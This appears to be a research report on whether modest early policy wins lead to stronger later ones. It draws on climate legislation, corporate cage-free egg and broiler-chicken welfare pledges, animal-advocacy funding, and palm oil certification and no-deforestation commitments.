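The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, supported clean energy with tax credits and spending rather than a general price on carbon. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) describes it as the kind of policy most likely to win voters over, because it promised benefits soon and had few direct costs.

The supporters didn't appear in time to save it. Congress had passed the law with one party's votes, and in 2025 it repealed part of it with the other's. An article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes research in which 81% of Democrats and half of Republicans thought that green projects helped their local economy. But many politicians were claiming credit for the projects, and voters found it hard to tell who deserved it. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* also blames the lack of organisation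 among the workers who benefited, and recommends that governments fund efforts to inform and mobilise such people.

Three years may have been too short a test, since California's clean-energy firms had eight years to grow before the referendum. Even so, the repeal counts against the idea that benefits alone create defenders.

*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026), by Huilin Luo, Wei Peng and colleagues, raises a different problem. Meckling, who had helped to develop the case for sequencing, was a co-author. The study compared American climate policies that start with incentives to those that start with penalties, such as a carbon price. In the model, starting with incentives did not avoid the need for penalties of similar size later if the country was to reach the same long-term emissions cuts. Scimex's *‘Carrots’ can’t save the climate* reports that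 when the model delayed the carbon price until 2035 or 2045, the price had to be as high as it would have been without any incentives, or higher.

This weakens the argument from falling costs but not the political argument, because the model calculates how large a penalty the country needs, not whether Congress would pass it. If the early measures don't reduce the penalty needed later, they have to make it easier to pass, by enough to justify the years of delay.

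The effect of a first concession probably depends on who gains from it. The people in the crowding-out experiments answered within minutes and had nothing at stake, whereas a solar company takes years to grow but then has a payroll to protect and a reason to lobby. A first concession might therefore weaken the demand for more immediately but strengthen it some years later, provided that it creates someone who would profit from a stricter rule. A company's statement of principle creates hardly anyone like that, but a contract that leads a supplier to rebuild its barns does, because the supplier would then want its competitors to have to spend the money too.

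## From cage-free eggs to better conditions for meat chickens

In 2015 about 6% of US hens lived outside cages, and the share has since reached 46%, according to Faunalytics. Food companies had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and several states had banned the cages. Soon after the first big wave of promises, campaigners made a harder demand of food companies, asking for better conditions for the chickens they sell as meat. This is a useful test of the escalation ladder because the same groups made both demands of the same kinds of company.

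### A short promise and a long one

Campaign groups began asking companies for cage-free eggs in the 1990s, but most pledges date from 2015 or later. The pledge has a single condition. The most common deadline was 2025, when more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of those made worldwide, fell due.

In 2016, while companies were still signing cage-free pledges, campaigners launched the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC), known in Europe as the European Chicken Commitment. Its most common deadline is 2026. Royal Holloway (2022), a college of the University of London, published the terms when it signed. Suppliers may keep no more than 30 kilograms of chicken per square metre, and they must use breeds that are on an approved list or meet a welfare standard. They must also provide better-equipped housing with natural light, use a more humane method of slaughter and undergo outside audits. The European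 version adds a sixth condition, that farms must follow EU welfare law wherever they are in the world.

Campaigners care most about the breed. Most meat chickens come from breeds that put on muscle faster than their hearts, lungs and legs can support, and Anima International's *Historic victory for animals* argues that better housing cannot solve this.

When campaigners started asking companies to commit to better conditions for meat chickens, most companies still had about nine years to meet their cage-free egg pledges. The groups knew how many companies had pledged but had little evidence of how many would follow through.

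### What each promise costs

Wisner (2025), in *EGG COST MYTHS WE ARE NO LONGER BUYING*, an article for The Humane League, puts the extra cost of producing a dozen cage-free eggs at 19 cents, or 25%. An older comparison of American hen houses found a larger difference. Eggs from an aviary, a barn in which hens can move between levels, cost about 36% more per dozen to produce than eggs from cages, according to The Poultry Site's *Effects of Housing System on the Costs of Commercial Egg Production*. Buildings and equipment cost 16.2 cents a dozen in the aviary and less than 6 cents with cages. WATTAgNet's *Cage free egg production more cost than benefits* reports that running costs were almost 14 cents a dozen higher in the aviary. The total difference was about 24 cents a dozen, or two cents an egg.

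The most careful estimate for chicken comes from Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system on economics*, which covers six European countries. Meeting the commitment would add 43 to 49 euro cents to the cost of producing a kilogram of meat. The European poultry processors' association had earlier paid the consultancy ADAS for a study, which estimated that costs would rise by 37.5%, according to eFeedLink's *EU broiler production costs may spike by 37.5%* (2024).

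| | Cage-free eggs | Better Chicken Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | One: no cages | Five: space, breed, housing, slaughter, audit |
| Most common deadline | 2025 | 2026 |
| Extra production cost | 19 to 24 US cents a dozen | 43 to 49 euro cents per kilogram of meat |
| Extra cost as a percentage | 25 to 36% | 19 to 20% (37.5% in the industry's study) |
| Pledges due by 2025 that companies had fulfilled by February 2026 | 64% | 6% |

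Higher-welfare chicken, then, may cost no more than cage-free eggs in percentage terms. But the two products differ in how much they matter to the company. Eggs are a minor ingredient for many signatories, and some can do without them. PepsiCo expects to keep part of its promise by replacing eggs with substitutes, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026), but a fried-chicken restaurant can't replace its chicken.

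KFC buys around 40 million chickens a year in the UK and Ireland, according to an estimate in Compassion in World Farming's *Tell KFC to stop serving Frankenchickens*. Wageningen's average extra cost at the farm is about 19 euro cents per kilogram of live bird. If British farms faced the same increase, it would add nearly half a euro to the cost of a 2.5-kilogram bird and about €19 million a year to the cost of KFC's chickens.

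### One condition or five

A low fulfilment rate for a composite ask, one that bundles several demands, can hide a good deal of progress. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of meeting each of four conditions by the deadline but only a 10% chance of changing the breed. If these chances are independent, its chance of meeting all five conditions is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. Yet such companies would meet 3.7 of the five conditions on average.

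A composite ask is also harder to check. To verify a cage-free pledge, a campaigner only has to find out whether the supplier's hens live in cages. But the space each meat chicken has changes from week to week as the birds grow. Farmers commonly send 20 to 30% of the flock to slaughter about a week early to make room for the rest. The BCC allows them to do this only once per flock, and a photograph of the barn can't show whether they complied. Fast growth is also harder for shoppers to picture than a cage, because a chicken that has grown too quickly looks normal to most people.

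Campaigns still have good reasons to bundle demands. They can win several improvements in one negotiation, and a farmer about to build a barn would rather learn all the requirements at once than rebuild it five years later.

### How the egg pledges turned out

The cage-free egg pledges went well at first. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports a count by the Open Wing Alliance, an international network of animal groups, which found that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89% in its previous count. Some companies moved fast, such as Viking Cruises, which reached 99% cage-free eggs a year after publishing its commitment.

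This rate is a share of companies, not eggs, so a small café chain counts as much as a supermarket. If the biggest buyers are the slowest to change, the share of promised eggs that are cage-free is lower than 92%.

By February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics. That figure includes pledges due before 2025, nearly all of which companies had kept, so they must have kept a much smaller share of those due in 2025. If about as many pledges were due before 2025 as during it, companies had kept only about 35% of the 2025 group. Some of the other companies may be late or slow to report. Ahold Delhaize, the fourth-largest American grocery company, delayed its 2025 deadline and then, after a campaign, promised to finish by 2032.

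American food manufacturers have a better record. Most of those assessed in The Humane League's *DID THESE COMPANIES KEEP THEIR PROMISES?* (2026) had followed through, including Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's, although some had removed their policies or stopped reporting. Grocers matter more to the total because they sell more than half of the country's eggs.

American companies had also promised more cage-free eggs than farmers were producing. One researcher estimated that meeting these pledges would require 75% of the country's hens to be cage-free by 2025. The Humane League expects the share to reach half by 2027. A survey of egg producers in FMI's *Executive Summary of Challenges Associated with the Transition to Cage Free Eggs* found that farmers are more willing to convert their barns when buyers offer contracts that cover their costs plus a margin. A pledge alone gives a farmer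 little reason to borrow for a new barn.

### Pledges and cage bans

Cage bans make it hard to tell how much the pledges achieved, since some companies may only have been obeying the law. The bans also remove the main commercial objection to keeping a pledge, which is that a competitor might undercut the company on price. Wisner notes that the retailer Target charged $2.99 for a carton of cage-free eggs in Michigan, where selling eggs from caged hens is illegal, and $4.69 for the same carton in Chicago.

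The best evidence that pledges matter in their own right is a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which Faunalytics describes. After the researchers accounted for the laws, each new corporate pledge was associated with an average rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens outside cages, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges. Growing public concern could have caused both the pledges and the shift away from cages, so the study doesn't prove that pledges helped move hens out of cages, but it suggests that they did.

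The egg campaign may also have created allies among farmers, comparable to California's clean-energy companies. No state has repealed a cage-free law like California's. In a survey that The Humane League cites, 63% of farmers supported such laws and none opposed them, though the survey may have reached mostly farmers who had already converted their barns.

In Canada, the same kind of investment can work against campaigners. The egg industry there has largely moved to "enriched" cages, which give each hen about 20% more space than the old ones, plus a perch and a nest box. Only 18% of Canadian hens are cage-free. A farmer who has just bought enriched cages will be reluctant to scrap them, even though 75% of Canadians say such cages are unacceptable.

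### Eight restaurant companies leave the BCC

Companies have a much worse record on chicken. By February 2026, they had fulfilled 35% of the BCC pledges due by 2025 in Europe, but only 1% of those in North America. Of all the companies with pledges due by then, 76% had publicly reported no progress. More than 350 other pledges were due in 2026.

In February of that year, eight companies with 18 restaurant brands in Britain left the BCC together. They included KFC, Nando's, Burger King and The Restaurant Group, which owns the noodle chain Wagamama. They announced a replacement, the Sustainable Chicken Forum, in UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress*. Its members promise to keep improving chickens' welfare but no longer promise to change the breed.

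The companies said that demand for chicken had never been higher and that bird flu and refused planning applications were limiting supply. Citing the ADAS study, they added that slower-growing breeds would raise greenhouse gas emissions by 24.4% and water use by 34.5%, and that a Europe-wide switch, with the extra space it needs, could cut poultry production by up to 44%.

The figure of 44% is plausible if nobody builds new barns, but most of the loss would come from the extra space. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* gives Wageningen's numbers for a Dutch farm that can house 90,000 conventional birds at a time and raises 7.45 flocks a year. Under the commitment it would house 63,500 birds and raise 6.52 flocks, so it would produce 38% fewer birds. Slower growth alone would reduce the number of birds by about an eighth, and the meat by somewhat more, since slower-growing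 birds yield less of it. British suppliers had already been moving to the lower density, as the companies pointed out, so changing the breed would cause a further loss much smaller than 44%.

The companies' point about emissions is stronger, although they probably overstated it. Wageningen found that the commitment would raise emissions in the Netherlands by 11% per kilogram of meat, less than half the companies' figure, and would reduce antibiotic use by 80 to 85%. According to Ryan, the editor of the trade magazine *Poultry Business*, the British campaign group Compassion in World Farming called claims that better breeds harm the environment "unfounded". That goes too far, because the group's own advisers to food companies, Compassion in Food Business, had acknowledged in *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024) that the birds eat more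 feed for the same amount of meat and that this creates environmental difficulties.

The campaigners had better answers on supply and timing. Compassion in World Farming told Poultry News that chicken meeting the BCC was available, and that there would be more of it as the retailer Marks & Spencer expanded its range. Waddell (2026) reported in *NGOs call out companies for backtracking on Better Chicken Commitments* that in March the group joined The Humane League UK and the RSPCA, another animal charity, in an open letter reminding the companies that they could have asked for more time. KFC had signed in 2019, Nando's in 2020 and Burger King in 2021. According to The Ecologist's *Food brands break Frankenchickens promise*, The Humane League UK said that none of them had done anything since to change the breed.

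Leaving together was probably safer for the companies than leaving alone. A single restaurant chain that broke its promise would have been the obvious next target, but campaigners now had eight companies to pursue. They have since targeted KFC, Wagamama and Nando's one at a time, with letters for supporters to send to each company's managers.

KFC still has the commitment in many other countries, and Nando's had met four of the six European conditions and almost met a fifth, on space, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Tell Nando's to stop serving Frankenchickens*. Campaigners estimate that about 80% of British chicken production now meets the lower density and that 95% of the birds have natural light and something to peck or perch on, both rare in 2017. About 110 BCC pledges that apply to Britain remain. But slower-growing breeds still make up only 5 to 10% of British production.

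The Forum also looks like an attempt to pre-empt regulation. One of its stated aims is to contribute to the British government's review of breeding practices, and the government has so far said only that it will support voluntary moves away from fast-growing breeds. World Animal Protection, at least, became no easier to satisfy, unlike the activists in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. It responded to the withdrawal by calling for a legal ban.

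### Where farmers did change the breed

The Netherlands changed first. In 2021 its supermarkets decided to switch all their fresh chicken during 2023 to a higher-welfare label from the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals, according to *Welfare, environmental impact and economy of broiler chicken production*. The label's standard is stricter than the BCC. Faunalytics attributes the switch to cooperation along the whole supply chain. Shoppers pay between about $1 and $2 a pound more for Dutch chicken breasts from slower-growing birds than for conventional ones. In Britain, the retailers Marks & Spencer and Waitrose have also stopped using fast-growing breeds.

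Norway's meat industry went further in January 2026, when the country's largest meat producer, Nortura, and the industry's association promised that the whole country would stop raising fast-growing chickens by the end of 2027. PoultryMed's *Norway to Phase Out Fast-Growing Broiler Breeds* (2026) describes the declaration as binding and names two of the replacement breeds, Ranger Gold and Hubbard JA787, both on the BCC's approved list. Norway passed no law requiring this. Anima International had campaigned there for six years, protesting publicly against McDonald's and other chains while meeting privately with producers.

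In both countries nearly everyone switched at the same time. A Norwegian farmer who switches to a slower-growing breed will not lose customers to a neighbour, because the neighbour has to switch as well. A British restaurant chain had no assurance that its competitors would switch too. Norway also had less to change, since about 40% of its chickens were already slower-growing breeds.

### Did the egg pledges help?

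Nobody seems to have published a count of how many companies that signed the BCC had already promised to go cage-free. More than 2,750 companies have made cage-free pledges. Even if every company with a 2026 deadline for chicken were among them, those companies would make up only about one in eight, though companies with other deadlines would add some. The BCC has made little headway outside Europe and North America, so most companies elsewhere that pledged to go cage-free have probably not signed it.

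Keeping a promise on eggs did not guarantee that a company would keep its promise on chicken. Compassion in World Farming's *Tell Wagamama to stop serving Frankenchickens* notes that The Restaurant Group buys only free-range shell eggs in Britain, but the company still left the BCC. Progress on eggs and chicken seems to go together across regions, with Europe leading on both, but European shoppers, laws and campaign groups could explain that pattern even if the egg pledges did not lead to progress on chicken.

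There is little sign of lock-in from eggs to chicken either. The eight companies gave a long list of reasons for leaving the BCC, and UKHospitality's announcement never mentions eggs. Executives may have felt privately that they had done enough for animals, but they did not say so publicly, though it would have been an easy argument to make.

The simplest explanation is that the egg and chicken industries are too separate for a pledge in one to have much effect on the other. Different farmers raise laying hens and meat chickens, in different barns. An egg farmer who wants his rivals to give up cages gains nothing when a chicken farmer changes breed, so the allies that campaigners won with the cage-free demand were of little use in the chicken campaign. The campaigners' own staff, money and experience were most of what carried over, and some of that experience misled them. British campaigners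 have since acknowledged that they modelled their chicken strategy on the egg campaign and overestimated how quickly pledges to change the breed would lead to action.

Lock-in is easier to find within the BCC itself. The companies said they were leaving after "making significant progress" on its conditions, and they presented the Forum as the next phase of that progress. They had made the cheaper changes first, which helped them justify dropping the expensive one. The BCC combined all the conditions in a single pledge, but a company could still choose the order in which it met them.

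In Norway, campaigners won the breed change first and are now asking for more space per bird. Because slower-growing birds take longer to raise, the industry will need new barns, and Anima International wants it to build them to meet the commitment's density standard. If that works, the expensive breed change will have made the extra space cheaper to provide. The industry has until the end of 2027 to complete the breed change, so it is too early to say whether it will also provide the space.

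## What early wins gave the campaigning groups

So far, this report has used "momentum" mainly to mean a change inside companies. A win can also change the group that won it, by bringing in money, practised negotiators and a reputation that executives take seriously. The group can then use this added capacity on a different company or issue.

Burger King and the pancake chain IHOP first pledged to make only 2 to 5% of their eggs cage-free. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, such pledges led the chains' suppliers to start producing cage-free eggs, which made it easier to supply more later. (Open Philanthropy, the campaigns' main funder, is now called Coefficient Giving.) In early 2016 both chains made full cage-free pledges, which The Humane League's *2016-2017 Proposal for International Campaign Expansion* (2016) lists among the group's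 wins. IHOP's owner agreed after talks, but Burger King signed only after a public campaign, even though its earlier pledge had helped with supply.

### Where the money came from

The Humane League spent about $400,000 in 2013, according to its director at the time, Coman-Hidy (2014). In *The Humane League*, Gunther (2016) reported that by 2015 the group had about 25 full-time staff and a budget of about $1 million. Animal Charity Evaluators (2018) put the group's 2017 budget at $4.5 million and worried that it was growing too fast. According to figures the group gave Animal Charity Evaluators (2023), it spent $20.3 million in 2022, about fifty times as much as in 2013. Its spending has changed little since. In *The Humane League* (2025), Animal Charity Evaluators counted 139 staff, including part-timers and contractors.

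Much of this growth came from one donor, Open Philanthropy, which lists 14 grants to the group since 2016, totaling about $62.9 million. In 2023 the group said that Open Philanthropy provided nearly half of its revenue.

The wins may have attracted the grants. Campaigners won cage-free pledges from the big catering companies and McDonald's in 2015, and the first large grants arrived at the start of 2016. But Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended The Humane League since 2012, two years before its corporate egg campaign began, so a rich donor looking for a good animal charity might have found it anyway.

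The campaigning groups gained some of their capacity from small early wins, before the large grants. From about 2005, student activists persuaded universities to buy cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy credits these campaigns with training people who later led the corporate campaigns and with pressuring caterers such as Aramark.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with The Humane League, August 22, 2016* (2016) records that the group spent $175,000 of the first grant in seven months, mostly on new staff, including campaigners, a lawyer, designers and a media specialist. The group went from targeting about three companies at a time to 14, and built campaign websites in two days instead of up to two weeks. More than 100 articles mentioned its campaigns or the cage-free pledges in 2016, compared with two or three in 2015. A donor could have funded most of this without any earlier win, although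 the media specialist would have had less to publicise.

### How a reputation for winning saves money

Early wins gave the campaigning groups a record of winning, which donors can't buy for them. An executive deciding whether to resist a campaign has to guess how much damage it could do and whether the group will see it through, and the group's record informs that guess.

Suppose a full campaign would cost a company $5 million and the group's ask would cost it $2 million. If the executives think there is a 30% chance that the group will persist, they expect to lose $1.5 million by refusing, so they refuse. If the group's earlier wins raise that estimate to 60%, the expected loss is $3 million, so they should agree. The group then wins with a few meetings instead of a year of protests, and its staff can move on to the next company.

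Open Philanthropy reports that in many cases companies agreed after campaigners showed them the plan for a campaign. The Humane League boasted in its proposal that in recent years it had "never failed to win a commitment from a campaign target". It listed 70 companies that had signed in the first five months of 2016, half of them after a public campaign and half after outreach alone.

That split fits the idea of a credible threat but doesn't prove it. Some of the 35 companies that signed without a campaign may have been willing anyway. The group was also applying for money. Its categories are rough too, since it lists Walmart under outreach, while Open Philanthropy says Walmart signed after a major campaign.

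A reputation earned on a cheap ask is less likely to win an expensive one. If the ask in the example cost $4 million, the executives would give in only if they were more than 80% sure that the group would persist. Thorbjørn Schiønning, campaigns director at Anima International, makes a similar point in *Toby Schiønning on "fair cop" and a new model for corporate campaigning*, an interview on the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp. He thinks the "gold rush" of cage-free pledges led campaigners to overestimate their strength, and guesses that winning better conditions for meat chickens is five times as hard.

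Groups can also lose their reputation quickly. Schiønning says that many have given up on a target after six or twelve months and moved to another. Companies notice this and learn to hold out a little longer, even against a group that intends to continue.

### Would the later pledges have come anyway?

Open Philanthropy gave four groups a total of $3 million for the American egg campaigns. More than 200 companies signed pledges, including the 25 largest grocers. Yet Open Philanthropy concedes that "much or all of the success may have been inevitable" after the early pledges, which came before its grants. It calls the McDonald's pledge of September 2015 a "critical domino" because Taco Bell, Wendy's and other chains followed within months.

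If that is right, the early wins mattered a great deal, but through competition between companies rather than the groups' new staff. In early 2015, California's rules on space for hens also took effect, covering eggs sold in the state as well as those produced there, and undercover films of egg farms reached national television. Some of the later signers may have been responding to these events rather than to McDonald's.

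Grocers' pledges do not seem to have been automatic. McDonald's had already signed, but 23 of the 42 retailers on The Humane League's 2016 list followed only after a public campaign. They might have signed a few years later without one, in which case the extra staff secured earlier pledges but not necessarily earlier changes in the barns.

### The Open Wing Alliance

The Humane League founded the Open Wing Alliance in 2016 so that local groups could campaign together against international companies. It grew from five groups to almost 100 in six years. Coefficient Giving counted 96 members in 68 countries in mid-2025, and Open Wing Alliance (2026) puts the number at over 80.

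The alliance offers new groups training and a library of more than 200 guides, so they start with some of the experience The Humane League gained from its own early campaigns. It also offers grants of up to $100,000 a year, and in 2026 it gave about $1.9 million to 28 groups. Much of the alliance's money also came from Open Philanthropy, which made three grants for the alliance worth about $7.2 million in all, on top of its general support for The Humane League. The alliance's growth is therefore weak evidence that wins bring in the money for further wins.

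The alliance's members won 140 cage-free pledges in 2024, but companies had already carried out 72 of them. Animal Charity Evaluators says these mostly put existing practice in writing and gave the groups experience. Such pledges do little for hens, and their value depends on what the groups win later. In South Korea, the alliance is paying a group new to cage-free work to seek a 5 to 10% cage-free pledge from one large company, similar to Burger King's first promise.

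### The cost of checking old pledges

In August 2016 The Humane League hoped to finish its American egg campaign within the year. It thought one employee might handle the remaining work while the others moved on to campaigning for meat chickens. It also planned to contact each company at least once a year to check on its pledge.

By 2025, the group was spending 40% of its budget of about $22 million on programmes to make companies keep their egg and chicken pledges. That is nearly $9 million a year, more than twenty times its total spending in 2013. In 2024 it pursued 252 companies over egg pledges. Of the 129 it contacted in the United States, 55 entered into talks and 22 began reporting progress. In September 2025, Animal Charity Evaluators found that companies had reported no progress on 58% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of the year.

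The work of checking pledges builds up because a group has to check each one every year until the company keeps it. A group that wins 50 pledges a year, each with a ten-year deadline, will have 500 to check by the tenth year. If each takes two days of staff time a year, the group needs four or five full-time employees for checking alone. Pledges that companies try to drop take much longer. Campaigners fought Ahold Delhaize for more than two years before it agreed to a new deadline.

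Checking old pledges may still be a better use of money than winning new ones. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that The Humane League's work on existing egg pledges helps about 11 hens per dollar, compared with about two animals per dollar for the Open Wing Alliance. Both figures are very uncertain, the second especially. But money spent on old pledges can't fund the next demand. A researcher at The Humane League explored possible fish welfare demands in 2022, then left for a fish charity because the group could not afford to take up the work.

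There is less evidence that donors are tiring. In 2023 The Humane League expected to lose its second-largest regular donor, who had changed priorities, and 990finder's *The Humane League*, which draws on tax filings, shows a 21% fall in revenue in 2025. But over the same period Open Philanthropy raised its annual grant from $8.4 million to $10 million. Staff do get tired. Schiønning, who has worked on meat chickens for nearly ten years, says he feels drained and has seen the same in colleagues.

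### Saving up, and waiting

Schiønning advises saving money for a few large campaigns and being slow to start them. Anima International set aside about seven million kroner to press McDonald's in Norway to give chickens more space. It was also preparing to commit a million pounds to a British campaign against the sandwich chain Pret A Manger. It tells the companies how much it is ready to spend, so they don't expect it to leave after three months. Schiønning admits he doesn't yet know whether this works.

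Groups hold off on public campaigns partly because of cost. Schiønning estimates that a group can negotiate with 20 companies for the price of one public campaign. Groups also learn from these talks. Suppliers, for example, warned Anima years in advance that KFC would not keep its chicken pledge. When another company quietly narrowed its cage-free promise, one of Schiønning's colleagues wanted to start a campaign, but the group kept talking and the company went back to its original promise. Anima had praised the company publicly when it first signed, and Schiønning thinks this gave the group some leverage. In Poland, where Anima was harsher for years, many companies don't trust it.

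This is one campaigner's experience, mostly in Denmark and Norway, where companies may be easier to talk to. A group that always waited would also stop being a threat. The advice makes most sense for a group that already has a reputation to protect. A new group may need a quick public win before anyone will respond to it.

### Do welfare reforms distract from larger aims?

Many animal advocates want to end animal farming rather than improve it. Some object that welfare reforms make the public complacent and use up money and staff that could go to more fundamental change.

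On the first point, Animal Charity Evaluators found that reforms have a negligible or slightly favourable effect on public attitudes, though it describes the evidence as limited. It adds that most people are already complacent about farm animals, so reforms can hardly make them much more complacent. Reforms also tend to make animal products more expensive, which should reduce consumption a little. These are reasonable replies about the public, but they don't address the second point, which is about the movement itself.

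The Humane League's accounts partly support the objection about money. Nearly half of its spending in 2013 went to online ads. In 2022 ads and social media together made up about 3%, and after a donor stopped paying for ads that promoted vegetarian food, the group planned to spend about $217,000 on them in 2024, little more than in 2013. At a 2017 conference, staff from three of the groups Open Philanthropy funded said that after cage-free they would campaign for people to eat fewer eggs. A reader of Open Philanthropy's account saw the risk early, pointing out that the grants covered only cage-free work.

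Whether this counts as diversion depends on where the money and staff would otherwise have gone. If Open Philanthropy would never have paid for vegetarian advertising, the egg campaigns took no money from it. But the staff who moved to corporate work might otherwise have done other work, and Animal Charity Evaluators acknowledges that the loss of support for more fundamental programmes could in principle cancel out the benefits of reform. It also warns that corporate campaigns may look better than other work partly because pledges are easy to count.

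### Telling capacity from momentum

If groups win harder demands mainly because they have more staff and training, donors can pay for those directly, and groups don't need to start with an easy demand. But if the earlier pledge itself makes a company more likely to agree, starting with an easy demand is worthwhile even for a well-funded group.

To separate the two, researchers would need to know how often new and experienced groups win the same costly ask, both from companies that have signed an earlier pledge and from companies that haven't. With made-up success rates, the two explanations predict the following:

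| Who asks, and which company | If only capacity matters | If only momentum matters |
|---|---|---|
| New group, no earlier pledge | 20% | 20% |
| New group, earlier pledge | 20% | 50% |
| Experienced group, no earlier pledge | 50% | 20% |
| Experienced group, earlier pledge | 50% | 50% |

Real figures would be messier, because selection could again look like momentum unless the companies were otherwise similar.

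The Open Wing Alliance's funding rules make the comparison harder. It funds work on meat chickens only in countries where the move to cage-free eggs is well advanced, because it finds that campaigns are much more likely to succeed there. In those countries, local groups have practice, retailers have dealt with a welfare pledge before, and the public may be unusually sympathetic, any of which could explain a win. The Alliance's grant records might be more useful. If groups that narrowly missed a grant later won as many pledges as those that narrowly got one, a lack of money was probably not holding them back.

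## Palm oil: from certification to no-deforestation policies

The first big win in the palm oil campaigns created an institution, whereas the egg campaigns had left larger and more experienced campaign groups. In 2004 the conservation group WWF, the consumer goods company Unilever and several others founded the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which sets a standard for plantations and certifies those that meet it. In December 2013 Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, made a much stricter promise, which was to keep oil from newly cleared forest out of its whole business, including the oil it bought from other companies. Most of the industry's big refiners made similar promises. This sequence looks like an escalation ladder, though nobody seems to have planned it as one.

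Palm oil goes into biscuits, soap and vehicle fuel, and Indonesia produces about half of it. The country lost 9.8 million hectares of old-growth forest between 2001 and 2019, as Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues (2022) found in *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion*. By 2019 almost a third of that land was oil palm plantation.

### What the first standard allowed

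Growers who wanted an RSPO certificate could not clear primary forest, which people have barely disturbed, for any planting after November 2005. They also had to spare areas of "high conservation value", such as the habitat of rare species, and get the consent of local communities. But they could clear forest that had already been logged, and plant up to 100 hectares on peat, which releases large amounts of carbon when drained. Members revised the standard in 2013 but banned neither practice. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, attribute this to the compromise that companies and campaigners needed to reach agreement.

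Joining the RSPO committed a grower to less than certification did. Each member set its own timetable for certifying its plantations and reported on it once a year. Carlson and colleagues mapped the Indonesian plantations of 59 member companies and found that only 34 had certified any plantations by early 2017. Companies usually started with their oldest plantations, where little forest remained to protect.

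Companies that used palm oil could promise even less, because of how traders sell certified oil. Suppose a soap maker uses 100 tonnes a year. It can buy oil that its suppliers have kept apart from uncertified oil from the mill onward, which takes separate tanks and careful records. It can buy "mass balance" oil, which a supplier makes by mixing certified and uncertified oil, selling no more as certified than it bought as certified. Or it can keep buying ordinary oil and pay certified growers for 100 credits, one for each tonne. Mass balance and credits both send money to certified growers, but the oil in the soap may still come from land that was rainforest two years ago. These cheaper methods made sense when there was too little certified oil to fill a tanker, but they also let a brand talk about sustainable palm oil without knowing where its own came from.

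### Greenpeace and Nestlé

In March 2010 Greenpeace released a video in which an office worker opens a KitKat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Nestlé, which makes the bar in most countries, was an RSPO member and had already promised to use only certified palm oil by 2015. Greenpeace wanted Nestlé to stop buying from Sinar Mas, an Indonesian group it accused of clearing rainforest and peatland. It did not ask Nestlé to bring the 2015 date forward.

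Nestlé stopped buying directly from Sinar Mas but still received some of the group's oil through other traders, so the campaign continued. In May the company promised to exclude businesses that owned or managed plantations linked to deforestation, and it brought in a non-profit, The Forest Trust, to help identify them. This promise was harder to keep than the one about certificates, because Nestlé now had to know who its suppliers' suppliers were.

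Golden Agri-Resources, the palm oil company of the Sinar Mas group, adopted its own forest policy in 2011. It then worked with Greenpeace and The Forest Trust on a method for identifying "high carbon stock" forests, meaning logged or regrowing forests that still stored enough carbon to be worth keeping. The RSPO's standard had left these forests largely unprotected.

Wilmar's policy of December 2013 used the same idea. It promised "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE). The policy required Wilmar and its suppliers to protect forests of high carbon stock as well as those of high conservation value, stop new planting on peat of any depth, and respect the rights of workers and local communities.

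Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance* that most of the companies with no-deforestation policies adopted them in 2013 or 2014, and that all were carrying them out by 2018. By 2020 the policies covered about 83% of palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia. After sixteen years, the RSPO had certified about a fifth of the world's palm oil.

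### Why a trader can reach growers that certification missed

Palm oil from many plantations passes through a small number of refining companies. In Indonesia, Stigler and colleagues counted 2,644 oil palm concessions, which are areas of land the government has allocated to companies for growing the crop. The fruit goes to 1,222 mills, and their oil goes to 75 refineries owned by only 32 corporate groups. Campaigners who want to influence thousands of plantations therefore have a few dozen companies to persuade.

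A certificate covers only the plantations a grower puts forward. A grower with ten plantations might certify the two oldest and go on clearing forest on the others. Under an NDPE policy, a trader should refuse oil from all ten, and from any other grower that clears forest, including those that never sought a certificate.

The average mill-owning group in the data had just over four mills, while the average refining group bought from 138 mills in a year. Stigler and colleagues found that 46% of plantations came under a no-deforestation pledge when traced to the owner of the mill they supplied, and 86% did when traced to the main refiner buying from that mill. These percentages exclude the many plantations the researchers could not trace, and they could link only about a third of mills to a refiner.

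Refiners have less influence over a mill than its owner does. A refiner had only a 47% chance of still buying from the same mill a year later, and the average mill sold to about two refining groups. If one refiner in ten refuses oil from cleared land, a mill can sell to the other nine, but if nine refuse, it has to accept whatever the tenth will pay. One trader's policy may therefore protect little forest until most of its competitors have adopted one too. British restaurant chains had a similar problem with slower-growing chickens, but in palm oil most of the big buyers adopted such policies within about two years.

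### What certification did for the forest

Carlson and colleagues used satellite images from 2001 to 2015 to track forest loss on 2,331 Indonesian plantations, of which 163 were certified or had formally begun the process. A simple comparison would have overstated the effect of certification, because certified plantations were older and had less forest to lose. They therefore matched each certified plantation with uncertified ones that had looked similar up to 2008.

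Certification reduced the rate of deforestation by a third, from an expected 9.8% of the remaining forest a year to 6.6%. But certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest left on Indonesia's oil palm plantations, so the total saved by 2015 was about 21 square kilometres. The researchers found no effect on the clearing of peat forest, and they could not credit certification with reducing fires.

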